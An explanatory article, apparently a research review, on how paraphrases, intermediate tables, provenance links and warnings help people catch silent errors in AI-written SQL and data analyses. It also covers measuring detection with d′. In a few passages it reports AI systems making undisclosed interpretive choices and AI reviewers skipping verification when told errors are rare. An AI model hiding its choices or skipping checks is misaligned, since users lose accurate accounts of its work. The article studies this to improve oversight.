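# Interfaces and explanations that help people verify AI-generated queries and data analyses

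## What does a person need to see to check an AI-generated query or analysis?

Text-to-SQL systems translate a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Someone types "total sales by region in the first quarter", a language model writes a query, and the database runs it and returns a small table of numbers. Other assistants write spreadsheet formulas or Python code instead, but the person still asks in English and gets back a number that a program computed. Many of the people who ask never read the program, and some would not be able to.

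*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL systems, distinguishes syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Semantic errors are usually silent errors, meaning mistakes that raise no error message and produce a plausible but wrong result. Designers have tried to help people notice silent errors with features such as plain-English descriptions of the query, step-by-step breakdowns, links back to the source data, and warnings.

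Many wrong answers come from silent errors, where a query runs cleanly and returns a believable but incorrect result. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), twenty people who knew SQL each answered twelve database questions. Ten used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o, and ten wrote their own queries. Silent errors accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers from the assistant's users and 26 of the 43 from people writing SQL by hand. For example, one question asked how many authors are named Adam, and four of the assistant's ten users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, returning 39 instead of 21. The assistant's users spent 31% less time per question, and much of their effort went into checking SQL they hadn't written.

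GPT-4o is now an old model. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus, working as an agent that could explore the database, correctly answered roughly 95 to 97% of a set of new questions. Those questions had verified answers, though, and a colleague's request rarely comes with one. A low error rate is also little help to someone checking one particular number, because a wrong answer looks just like a correct one.

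### A small example with three errors

Queries like these consist mostly of four operations. A filter keeps only the rows that meet a condition. A join matches rows in one table with rows in another through a shared value. An inner join drops rows that have no match, while a left join keeps every row of the first table and leaves the missing fields blank. Grouping gathers the rows that share a value, such as a region. Aggregation computes a single number for each group, such as a sum or an average.

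Suppose a company has a table of five orders:

| Order | Customer | Month | Amount | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Jan | 100 | no |
| 2 | A | Feb | 200 | no |
| 3 | B | Jan | 300 | no |
| 4 | C | Mar | 400 | yes |
| 5 | D | Feb | 500 | no |

A second table, of customers, puts A and C in North and B in South. It has no row for D. A manager asks for "total sales by region in the first quarter" and means to exclude refunds, but doesn't say so. The model writes this:

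```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS total_sales
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON o.customer = c.customer
WHERE o.month = 'Jan'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

The result is North 100, South 300. It has the right columns and round, believable figures, and it is wrong for three reasons: the filter keeps only January, the inner join drops order 5 because customer D has no region on file, and nothing excludes refunds. Correcting the errors one at a time gives:

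| Version of the query | North | South | No region |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 100 | 300 | – |
| Filter covers January to March | 700 | 300 | – |
| Left join as well | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Refunds excluded as well | 300 | 300 | 500 |

The last row is what the manager wanted, and this query produces it:

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS total_sales
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers c ON o.customer = c.customer
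WHERE o.month IN ('Jan', 'Feb', 'Mar')
  AND o.refunded = 'no'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

Even in a case this small, the numbers are a poor guide to the errors. South is correct from the start because B's only order was in January, so a manager who checks it against a known figure will be reassured. Fixing the month alone changes North from 200 too low to 400 too high. The month error also hides the other two. While the January filter is in place, neither switching to a left join nor excluding refunds changes the output, since order 5 dates from February and order 4 from March. Someone who suspected the join, corrected it and saw the same output would reasonably conclude that the original join was fine.

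Real systems make all three kinds of error. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) sorted the mistakes of four text-to-SQL systems by the part of the query they affected. Of the 304 wrong queries from the best system, which used GPT-4, 42% had a mistake in the filter, 20% in a join and 10% in the grouping. The lost order resembles a case in *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), where a model used an inner join to combine a table of schools with a table of test scores and so dropped every school without scores. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which examines agents that build data pipelines, lists the same mistake as a typical join error.

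Refunds are a different sort of problem because nothing in the database would settle the matter. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, give the example of a firm where "revenue" means online sales excluding cancelled orders, a rule that the analysts know but the table definitions omit. They put 100 questions to three models, first with the table definitions alone and then with a short document of such rules added. Accuracy rose from about 45–50% to about 68%. The mechanism is hard to dispute, since a model can't look up a convention that nobody has written down, but the size of the gain deserves some caution because Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for recording these rules.

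### From the question to the claim

The manager's question goes through several stages before an answer reaches a slide deck. The model interprets the question and writes a query. The database runs the query in steps, each producing an intermediate table, until it reaches the result. Then someone, or the model, puts the result into a sentence. Each design for checking exposes a different part of this process.

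| Link | In the example | Design that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Total sales by region in the first quarter" | None needed: the manager wrote it |
| Interpretation | The quarter is January; refunds count as sales | Editable assumptions |
| Query | Inner join, January filter, sum by region | Paraphrase, step-by-step explanation |
| Intermediate tables | Orders 1–4 after the join, orders 1 and 3 after the filter | Intermediate tables on screen |
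| Result | North 100, South 300 | Provenance links to the source rows |
| Written claim | "South outsold North three to one" | Provenance links to the table cells |

Warnings don't fit in the table. A warning can point at any of these links without showing what is in it.

The interpretation is the easiest link to miss because the screen usually doesn't show it. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) calls this problem a silent choice, in which the request doesn't fully specify a calculation and the model chooses one without telling the user. One request in the paper asks for the "average rental price per day" of a set of films. If one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Both calculations are defensible. All four models tested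 returned the average of daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one also gave the other figure.

In 204 tests of this kind, the prompt asked the models to state their assumptions and offer alternatives, but they returned both interpretations in only 15 to 58% of the cases where they could compute each one on request. When a model left out an interpretation, it could usually compute it correctly if asked directly. The problem is therefore mostly disclosure, which designers can improve without waiting for a better model. Among commercial products, according to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's assistant rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous, and Databricks' asks for clarification where the people who set it up have told it to. When these products do answer, they give one interpretation and state it.

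An editable assumption shows the system's interpretation as a statement, and if the user changes it, the system redoes the analysis. For example, the system could show "Sales include refunded orders" to the user, who knows whether refunds should count.

The usual aid for people who don't read SQL is a paraphrase, a plain-English description of what the query does. A step-by-step explanation gives the same description one operation at a time, in order of execution. Either one helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the query actually does. "Adds up January orders by region, for customers who have a region on file" is faithful, and it makes the month error obvious. The phrase about customers also reveals the join error, though a busy reader might miss it. The paraphrase doesn't mention refunds, but it is still faithful because the query does nothing about them. "Total first-quarter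 sales by region" reads better and matches the question exactly, but it is unfaithful and hides all three problems.

Intermediate tables show what the operations did to the rows. Stanford CS145's teaching page *LLMs and SQL* uses the example of a request for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift". Two valid queries answer it, but one returns four users and the other returns one. The reason is hard to see in the SQL but easy to see in the tables. The query that returns four users filters out the Taylor Swift songs and keeps everyone who still has a row, so Mickey, who listens to both Taylor Swift and the Beatles, stays on the list because of the Beatles. In the sales example, the tables show just as clearly that five orders go into the join and four come out. A person still has to notice the missing row, which is much harder with five million orders than with five.

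An assistant's written claim can match the result table even when the table is wrong. Provenance is the record of which source cells or rows a result came from, and a provenance link takes the user from a result or claim to those cells or rows. Suppose the assistant writes "South outsold North three to one" and links the sentence to an incorrect result table. The cells hold 300 and 100, so the claim appears to check out. A link to the underlying orders would be more useful because it would show that the North figure came from a single January order. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that evaluators of AI-generated data narratives look for omissions that arose when an earlier step selected the records, as well as for figures that don't match. Provenance links are poorly suited to revealing omissions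 because they can highlight only rows that were used.

The manager therefore needs different evidence to catch each of the three errors. The month is visible in the query, in any faithful description of it and in the source rows. The lost order shows up most clearly as a change in the row count. For refunds, the manager has to compare what is on the screen with an unstated intention, which isn't possible until the screen mentions refunds.

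### Noticing, locating and repairing

Checking involves noticing, locating and repairing errors. Noticing is judging that something is wrong, as when a manager who remembers a 200 order in February realizes that the figure for North can't be 100. Locating is finding the cause, which here is the condition on the month. Repairing is changing the query or the request so that the answer is correct. A person can succeed at one task and fail at the next, and a design that helps with one may not help with the others.

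Studies often don't separate noticing an error from fixing it. Ning and colleagues had 26 people work with one of three kinds of interactive support or with none, and measured how often they ended up with a correct query. Success rates ranged from 53 to 60%, with no significant difference between the conditions. However, every query was wrong, and participants were asked to fix it, so the experiment measured only repair. Testing whether the same people would notice an error in everyday work, where most answers are right, would require a design that includes correct queries.

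Finding the faulty part of a query is hard even for software. *EXPO-SQL* (2026) explains that a wrong result doesn't directly show which clause caused it, because the final table reflects the combined effect of all the clauses. The paper's method runs the query clause by clause and looks for the point where a discrepancy appears, which is possible because training data come with a known correct result. A manager has no correct result to compare against and has to judge whether each step makes sense.

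For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check AI-written analyses. They recorded when an analyst noticed a possible problem separately from when the analyst confirmed or dismissed it. In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts started with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. In 31 cases they noticed a possible issue and kept investigating, and in 17 of those they turned to the data to ask whether the numbers made sense. Noticing a problem and investigating it often drew on different material, which is a reason to make it easy to move between explanations and tables.

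The study also recorded how a check can go wrong. One task asked how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI counted units, but the correct answer was the number of distinct products. One analyst looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. An expectation based on the AI's reading of a question can't reveal that the reading is wrong. The study doesn't estimate how often analysts notice mistakes in ordinary work, because it was small and qualitative and opened with a practice task containing an error, which made participants more alert to mistakes.

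*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper that grew out of a workshop at Microsoft, gave the name "co-audit" to any tool-assisted checking of AI output by a person. It describes a cycle of prompt, response and audit, in which prompt engineering helps the user write the request and co-audit tools help the user check the response. It also separates failures to understand what the user meant from failures to carry out an interpretation correctly, because a misunderstanding calls for a new prompt, while a faulty execution may need only an edit. Counting refunds was a misunderstanding, and the lost order was a faulty execution. The January filter could be either, and the result table doesn't show which.

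In their account, an audit can also end with the user deciding that the request itself was mistaken or incomplete. The corrected sales query could lead to this, because it reports 500 in sales with no region, nearly half of the quarter's total. The manager who asked for totals by region now has to decide what to do about customer D.

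## How can better error detection be told apart from greater confidence?

Suppose the company in the sales example adds a paraphrase under every result. A month later, its managers accept more answers, finish sooner and say they trust the assistant more. This would happen if the paraphrases helped them recognize correct answers, but also if the paraphrases merely sounded convincing, in which case the managers would be accepting more wrong answers too. To find out which is happening, researchers need a test that mixes outputs they know are right with outputs they know are wrong.

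### Measuring discrimination

In such a test, a person either accepts an output as correct or rejects it. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, so people who catch 60% of errors over-rely on the other 40%. Some papers use other names for these rates. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports an overreliance rate and an "underreliance" rate. Underreliance covers needless doubt or correction of error-free output, so its rate corresponds to the false alarm rate.

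Neither rate means much alone. Someone who rejects everything catches every error, and someone who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Discrimination is how well people tell correct from wrong outputs, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject. A common measure of it, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

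The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that each output gives a person some impression of how right it looks, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. If the person can tell the two kinds apart at all, the curve for correct outputs is centered on a higher value. The person accepts any output that looks better than some cutoff. If the two curves have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. Lowering the cutoff makes the person accept more outputs of both kinds but doesn't change d′. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones.

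The invented figures below show what could happen after a change to the screen:

| | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 69% | 69% |
| New screen, people only surer | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 67% | 82% |
| New screen, people discriminate better | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 77% | 83% |

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for studying how well people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. Alongside discrimination, it reports response bias, which measures people's general readiness to accept the advice. In the paper's model, greater readiness improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when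 the person is more accurate.

### Measures that can mislead

Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, depends on what share of the outputs the researchers made wrong. In the table, the screen that only increases people's confidence lowers accuracy by two points when half the outputs are wrong and raises it by 13 points when 5% are wrong. At 5%, its accuracy is almost as high as that of the screen that improves discrimination.

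Overall accuracy can also hide differences between a design's effect when the AI is right and its effect when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with various kinds of AI assistance. Some kinds helped when the AI's verdict was right but hurt when it was wrong, so total accuracy didn't rise. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't significantly change it when the AI was wrong (61.5 versus 64.0%). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

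Task completion has a different weakness, because someone who accepts a wrong answer has also completed the task. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, people using the assistant were faster than people writing SQL by hand, but they got 46% of their answers right, compared with 64% for the people writing by hand. The study was small, and that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the assistant and 4.2 without. Counting only correct completions is better, but a convenient query editor could raise that count without helping anyone notice that a query needs editing.

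Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved means little without a count of the errors that slipped through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets three more errors through per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust on AI reviewers that checked figures in short financial briefs. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The experiment shows how skipped checks can look like efficiency, though it doesn't show how people behave.

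Ease-of-use ratings favor designs that spare people effort, and checking takes effort. In a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Rai, Weiland and colleagues, features that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. But people preferred and trusted systems that felt less demanding, even when they performed worse using those systems. A paraphrase that repeats the user's question instead of accurately describing the query would probably get good ratings too.

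Trust scales ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I'm confident in the system". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425). They also used its explanations slightly more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust scores therefore track acceptance to some extent, but they don't show whether the accepted answers were right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of AI reasoning traces, therefore asks people whether the reasoning contains an error as well as whether they would trust the system. Positive remarks during a task also didn't reliably predict a correct answer in Ipeirotis and Zheng's recordings.

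### Three explanations of the same thirty answers

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, measured both error detection and acceptance of correct answers for text-to-SQL. Their 97 participants were undergraduates with no programming background. After practicing on ten other questions in the same format, each participant judged 30 answers, of which 17 were right and 13 wrong. They saw the question, the result of the model's query and an explanation, and could open a description of the database with a few sample rows. After each judgment, they learned whether the answer was right.

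The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three explanations:

- A confidence score, which averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of the SQL as it wrote it.
- The score plus highlighting on the words of the question that most influenced the model. For "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'", the strongest highlights fell on "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO".
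- The score plus a step-by-step explanation in plain English with views of the data, where the steps also had their own scores and highlights. For the airport question, the steps were to take all the airport records, keep those with the code AKO and return the name.

| Explanation | People | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | Overall accuracy | d′ (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
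| Confidence score | 30 | 68.82% | 49.48% | 60.44% | 0.48 |
| Score and highlighted words | 32 | 68.56% | 48.55% | 59.89% | 0.45 |
| Score, highlights and steps with data views | 35 | 72.77% | 45.27% | 60.85% | 0.49 |

The d′ values are calculated from the paper's group averages using the formula above; the paper itself doesn't report them. For example, people who had the step-by-step explanation accepted 72.77% of correct answers (z = 0.61) and 54.73% of wrong ones (z = 0.12), so their d′ is 0.61 − 0.12 = 0.49. Averaging across people before converting to z-scores tends to understate d′ when their cutoffs for accepting an answer differ, so the comparison between groups matters more than the absolute values.

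People who saw the steps, the fullest explanation, accepted about four percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the confidence score, and about four points more of the wrong ones. Differences that small could be chance in groups of 30 and 35. But the steps did not visibly improve people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, even though people took 36 seconds per question with the steps and 17 with the score alone. Overall accuracy would have given a different impression, because it was highest in the group that caught the fewest errors.

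Someone who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would have scored 56.67%, because 17 of the 30 answers were right. With each of the three explanations, participants scored only about three to four percentage points higher, and they missed roughly half of the errors. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the three was better than seeing the result alone.

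Some of the weakness came from what the explanations contained. Most of the model's confidence scores were above 95%, and participants complained that an answer with 99.99% confidence could still be wrong. Highlights show which words influenced a query, but a wrong query can draw on all the right words. One participant in the group with highlighted words wrote, "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning". Step-by-step explanations should be more useful because they describe what the query does, and the group that saw them did best on medium and hard questions. That group did much worse than the others on the extra-hard questions, but there were only three of those. Some people found the longer explanations complicated.

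#### Trust and learning

Before the experiment, participants filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust machines. Rai and colleagues used it to identify 14 people with unusually low trust and 14 with unusually high trust. Neither group differed significantly in accuracy from the 69 people in between. Participants also rated their trust in the system itself on a 12-item scale before and after the task. The average rating was 4.49 out of 7 before the task. It fell in all three experimental groups, but least among people who saw highlighted words.

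Rai and colleagues interpret that smaller fall in trust as a sign of more balanced trust. It could equally mean that these people learned less about the system's faults, since 43% of the answers they saw were wrong and a large loss of trust would have been reasonable. The group's d′ was no higher than the others', so there is little reason to prefer the more favorable interpretation.

The learning results are the best evidence in favor of highlighting. Over the 30 questions, accuracy and time spent per question both rose in the group with highlighted words, and both fell in the groups that saw the score alone or the full steps. Rai and colleagues suggest that people gradually learned to use the highlights, while the others lost interest or became confused and tired. This is plausible, and if so, short experiments could undervalue an explanation that takes practice. But the group with highlights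 still had the lowest accuracy over the whole session, so its improvement must have started from a lower point. Rai and colleagues also fitted straight lines to overall accuracy, which doesn't separate catching errors from accepting correct answers, and they didn't test whether the slopes differ reliably.

People in the two groups that saw more than a confidence score were generally more accurate when they spent longer on a question. This fits the idea that explanations work when people take time to read them, but doesn't prove it. People chose how long to spend, so the more careful ones may have taken longer.

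### When wrong answers are rare

Rai and colleagues' participants saw a wrong answer almost every other time. An assistant as accurate as Claude Opus was in the *LuthorSQL* tests would give one about every twenty to thirty questions. Suppose people with the step-by-step explanation check 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and keep the rates from the experiment:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
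| 50 wrong answers | 23 | 27 |
| 950 correct answers | 259 | 691 |

They would catch about 23 errors, miss 27 and raise 259 false alarms. Only 8% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, compared with 56% in the experiment. If they rechecked every rejected answer, they would do about twelve rechecks for each error found, which is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth the effort of twelve rechecks. Their overall accuracy would be 71%, whereas accepting every answer would give 95% accuracy but catch no errors.

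Rare errors also change how explanations compare. At the rates for the confidence score alone, people would catch about 25 of the 50 errors and raise 296 false alarms. The step-by-step explanation would lead to 37 fewer false alarms but two more missed errors. A company might accept that trade, but it would only be making people readier to accept answers, which it could probably do more easily by telling staff that 95% of the answers are right.

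People's rates would probably change as errors became rare, although these calculations assume they stay the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to report no target (a standardized effect of −1.80), with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. If a wrong query is the target, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms and more missed errors with the same d′.

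Such a shift could make checking feel much less burdensome while achieving very little. If d′ stayed at 0.49 and people became so reluctant to reject results that the false-alarm rate fell to 5%, they would catch only about 6 of the 50 errors and raise about 48 false alarms instead of 259.

The shift may be smaller than the visual search average for two reasons. First, Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects were overrepresented, which would inflate the average. Second, the shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, which continually reminds people that targets are rare, but a manager seldom learns whether each accepted answer was right. Rai and colleagues also gave feedback every time, but because 43% of the answers were wrong, the feedback would have taught participants to expect errors.

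Studies of people checking a model's output are closer to the case of text-to-SQL, but their results are less consistent. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) asked people to look for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated model drew a box around its suggestion. The easiest errors to spot were boxes around the wrong shape in images with no T. In one experiment, people handled 97% of these correctly when the model was right 80% of the time and 89% when it was right 90% of the time. Later experiments with less selectively recruited participants gave mixed results, and in one of them people did worse on these errors with the least accurate model. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research on automated systems more generally, which suggests that people monitor highly reliable systems less well. In one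 study it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Asking several people to check the same answer may not improve error detection. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When a tenth of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. A majority vote among seven judgments missed even more, because the students tended to err in the same direction.

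Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labeling platform where 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in test images and gave people feedback on them. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images when half of the test images showed them than when 20% did. A company could similarly mix queries it knows are wrong into its reviewers' work. This might keep reviewers alert, but it could also lead them to flag more correct queries as wrong. A visual task is also only a rough guide to how people read explanations of SQL.

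### Errors from an older model

Rai and colleagues used T5-base, a small language model that Google released in 2019, and trained it further to write SQL. They chose it partly because it was mediocre enough to produce many right and wrong answers. It answered 57.9% of the questions correctly on Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, where methods using GPT-4 later reached about 85%. T5-base's mistakes may not resemble those of current systems.

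A weaker model's errors could be easier to notice. It may choose an obviously irrelevant column, whereas a stronger model is more likely to fail on something subtle, such as whether revenue includes refunds. But the weaker model's errors could also be harder to notice, if a muddled query produces steps that a beginner can't follow. There is a little evidence that stronger models make harder errors. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, Ning and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit from interactive support mainly to the difficulty of the errors that the newer systems in their study made. But they proposed this explanation after the fact, and their experiment was about repairing errors.

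The same caution applies to experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Repeating Rai and colleagues' study with a current model would take a lot of work if errors occurred at a realistic rate. If 5% of answers were wrong, a set of 30 would contain one or two errors. To see 13 errors, as the original participants did, each person would have to judge about 260 answers, which would take more than two and a half hours at 36 seconds each.

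## Can people catch errors from a plain-English description?

A paraphrase spares people from reading SQL, but it adds a second translation. The first turns the question into a query, and the second turns the query back into English. If the second is accurate, a person can look for errors in the first by comparing the paraphrase with their question. Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009), in *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, proposed this check before large language models existed. One of their examples is a query that uses a table of employees twice, joins it to a table of departments and compares two salaries. In English it becomes "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers", and anyone can judge whether that was what they meant to ask.

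### Rules, models and hybrids

One way to paraphrase a query is to parse it and use rules to fill in a template for each part. *Explaining Structured Queries in Natural Language* (Koutrika, Simitsis and Ioannidis, 2010) describes an early system of this kind, which turns the query into a graph whose nodes are tables, columns and values. The links between nodes are labeled with phrases, some generated automatically and others written by the database's designer. For example, the template "[table] whose [column] is [value]" turns the condition `class = 2011` on a table of students into "students whose class is 2011". The system picks a central table as its subject and works outward, collecting the columns to return, the joins and the conditions. It then puts them into the fixed frame "Find … for …. Return results only for …."

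Applied to the sales query, this method would give roughly:

> Find the region of customers and the sum of the amount of orders, for orders placed by customers, for each region. Return results only for orders whose month is Jan.

Nobody would write this description by hand, but its last few words expose the date error. The lost order is harder to spot because "orders placed by customers" sounds like every order, including the one the inner join drops.

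Koutrika and colleagues also tried two smoother styles. One blends the columns, joins and conditions together, and the other uses phrases that a designer has written for larger parts of a query. A few SQL experts rated the results, and they often preferred the designer's phrases even to descriptions that other experts had written from scratch. When the researchers asked experts to write the SQL from the description, the experts found the plain clause-by-clause text easiest to use. The designer's phrases made the meaning easier to grasp but the joins harder to reconstruct.

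A useful way to test a plain-English description is to try to work out the query from it. If the description fits two queries that return different answers, it can't help a reader tell which one the system ran. For example, "Combine orders with customers" fails because it fits both an inner join and a left join.

Later researchers disagreed about whether more fluent descriptions were worth the risk of errors. *SQL-to-Text Generation with Graph-to-Sequence Model* (2018) criticized templates as hard to design and stilted, and used a neural network to write the descriptions instead. *What Do You Mean by That?* (2020) went back to templates because earlier learned methods couldn't guarantee a correct description of the query.

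Large language models can leave out a condition when they describe a query. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to explain 90 queries to a small database of movies. The models' one-sentence summaries were correct and complete for 52% of the queries with the weakest model and 77% with the strongest. For three of the models, more than half of the incorrect summaries were wrong because they left out a year. A summary of the sales query with the same fault would read "total sales by region", and the manager would have no reason to suspect that the figures cover a single month. Current models probably make this mistake less often, but a rule that prints every condition would prevent it.

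The same models also had to flag faults in the queries. Pusch and colleagues had planted faults in 75 of the 90 queries, and the models caught 68 to 89% of them. The models also wrongly flagged 0 to 47% of the 15 sound queries. But many of the planted faults were obviously absurd, such as an actor who "eats" a movie. A January filter, by contrast, is sensible in itself and is wrong only because the manager asked about a quarter.

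Hybrid systems use rules to determine the content of an explanation and a model to improve the wording. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) presents SQLsynth, which uses templates to describe each part of the query and a model to rephrase the descriptions. When the rules don't fully cover a query, the model writes the whole explanation, using rule-based ones as examples. The most unusual queries therefore lack the protection of rule-determined content, though they may well be the ones where people need it most.

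*InteracSPARQL* (Jian, Dong and Özsu, 2025) uses rules and a language model to explain queries in SPARQL, a language for querying linked data such as Wikidata. A parser breaks the query into a tree, and rules turn each branch into a short sentence, replacing coded identifiers with names. The model then makes the sentences more readable, working from them instead of interpreting the query afresh. In one example, the question asks for a TV show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and started in 1983. GPT-4o's query contained the condition `wdt:P1113 4`, which most people wouldn't understand. The explanation renders it as "Ensure the television series has exactly four episodes", which makes it obvious that the query checks the number of episodes instead of seasons.

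Jian and colleagues also ran a version of the reverse task, in which GPT-4o rebuilt queries from explanations of them. They scored each rebuilt query from 0 to 1 by how well its results matched the correct ones. On one benchmark, the average was 0.93 with the hybrid explanations and 0.83 with explanations a model wrote freely. Giving the free-writing model examples of good explanations didn't help (0.83), and removing the examples from the hybrid barely lowered its score (0.93). The rules, rather than the examples, therefore seem to keep the explanations complete. Some of the advantage may come from the snippets of original code in the hybrid explanations, which make a query easier to rebuild.

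In the human evaluation, 20 graduate-level participants compared pairs of explanations of the same query, rated each for appearance, clarity, completeness and usefulness, and chose a favorite. They strongly preferred the full hybrid to free writing without examples and to the hybrid without examples. Their preferences were mixed between the full hybrid and free writing with examples, whose format they liked even though they noticed that it left out important details. They could notice the omissions partly because a fuller explanation was beside it, and a manager who sees only one explanation can't make that comparison.

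Jian, Dong and Özsu (2026) conclude in the abstract of *InteracSPARQL* that structured explanations substantially improve people's understanding and their ability to correct queries. The evaluation in the paper's 2025 version only weakly supports this, because participants rated explanations but didn't have to decide whether a query was right or fix one that was wrong.

### What each description hides

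The check that Ioannidis and Simitsis proposed works only if the paraphrase is generated from the query. If the assistant works from the manager's question, or from a prompt in which the question influences it more than the SQL does, it will tend to produce the unfaithful "Total first-quarter sales by region". That sentence would look the same whatever query the model had written, so a manager who checks it is comparing the question with itself.

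Even a paraphrase that comes from the query can hide an error, depending on its wording:

| Description | January instead of the quarter | Order 5 lost | Refunds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Total first-quarter sales by region" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| "Combine orders with customers, keep orders in January, and add up the amounts by region" | Exposed | Hidden | Not mentioned |
| "Keep orders whose customer is in the customer table, keep those in January, and add up the amounts by region" | Exposed | Exposed | Not mentioned |

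The second and third descriptions are both faithful and differ only in how they describe the join. In a rule-based system, the person who writes the template for inner joins makes this choice once for every query. "Combine" is shorter and friendlier, but it leaves out the fact that an inner join can drop rows. The manager can learn from the third description that the query may drop orders, but not that it dropped one worth 500, because the text describes the operation and not its effect on the data. Some systems therefore show data alongside the text, such as intermediate tables in SQLucid and highlighted cells in the work of Berant and colleagues.

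The designer could add a rule that lists unused columns so that the description includes refunds, but most tables have many columns that a query doesn't need.

Another option is to show which words of the question led to each clause of the query. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends notes that do this, such as one linking `WHERE year = 2023` to the phrase "in 2023". For the sales query, a note would put `month = 'Jan'` next to "in the first quarter", so the manager wouldn't have to search for the difference. Notes would help less with the join, because no words in the question correspond to it.

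Software can compare the paraphrase with the question too. In *GBV-SQL* (2025), a model translates its query into a detailed description, checks the description against the question and rewrites the query if the two don't match. This could fix the January error before anyone saw it. It is less likely to fix the refund problem, because neither the question nor the query mentions refunds.

Designers can also make a model's explanation easier to verify. *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026) pairs each step of the explanation with SQL that can run on its own, then measures whether the steps agree with the final query. Agreement shows that the explanation matches the query, but only the person who asked the question can fully judge whether the query answers it.

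### Understanding a query and repairing it

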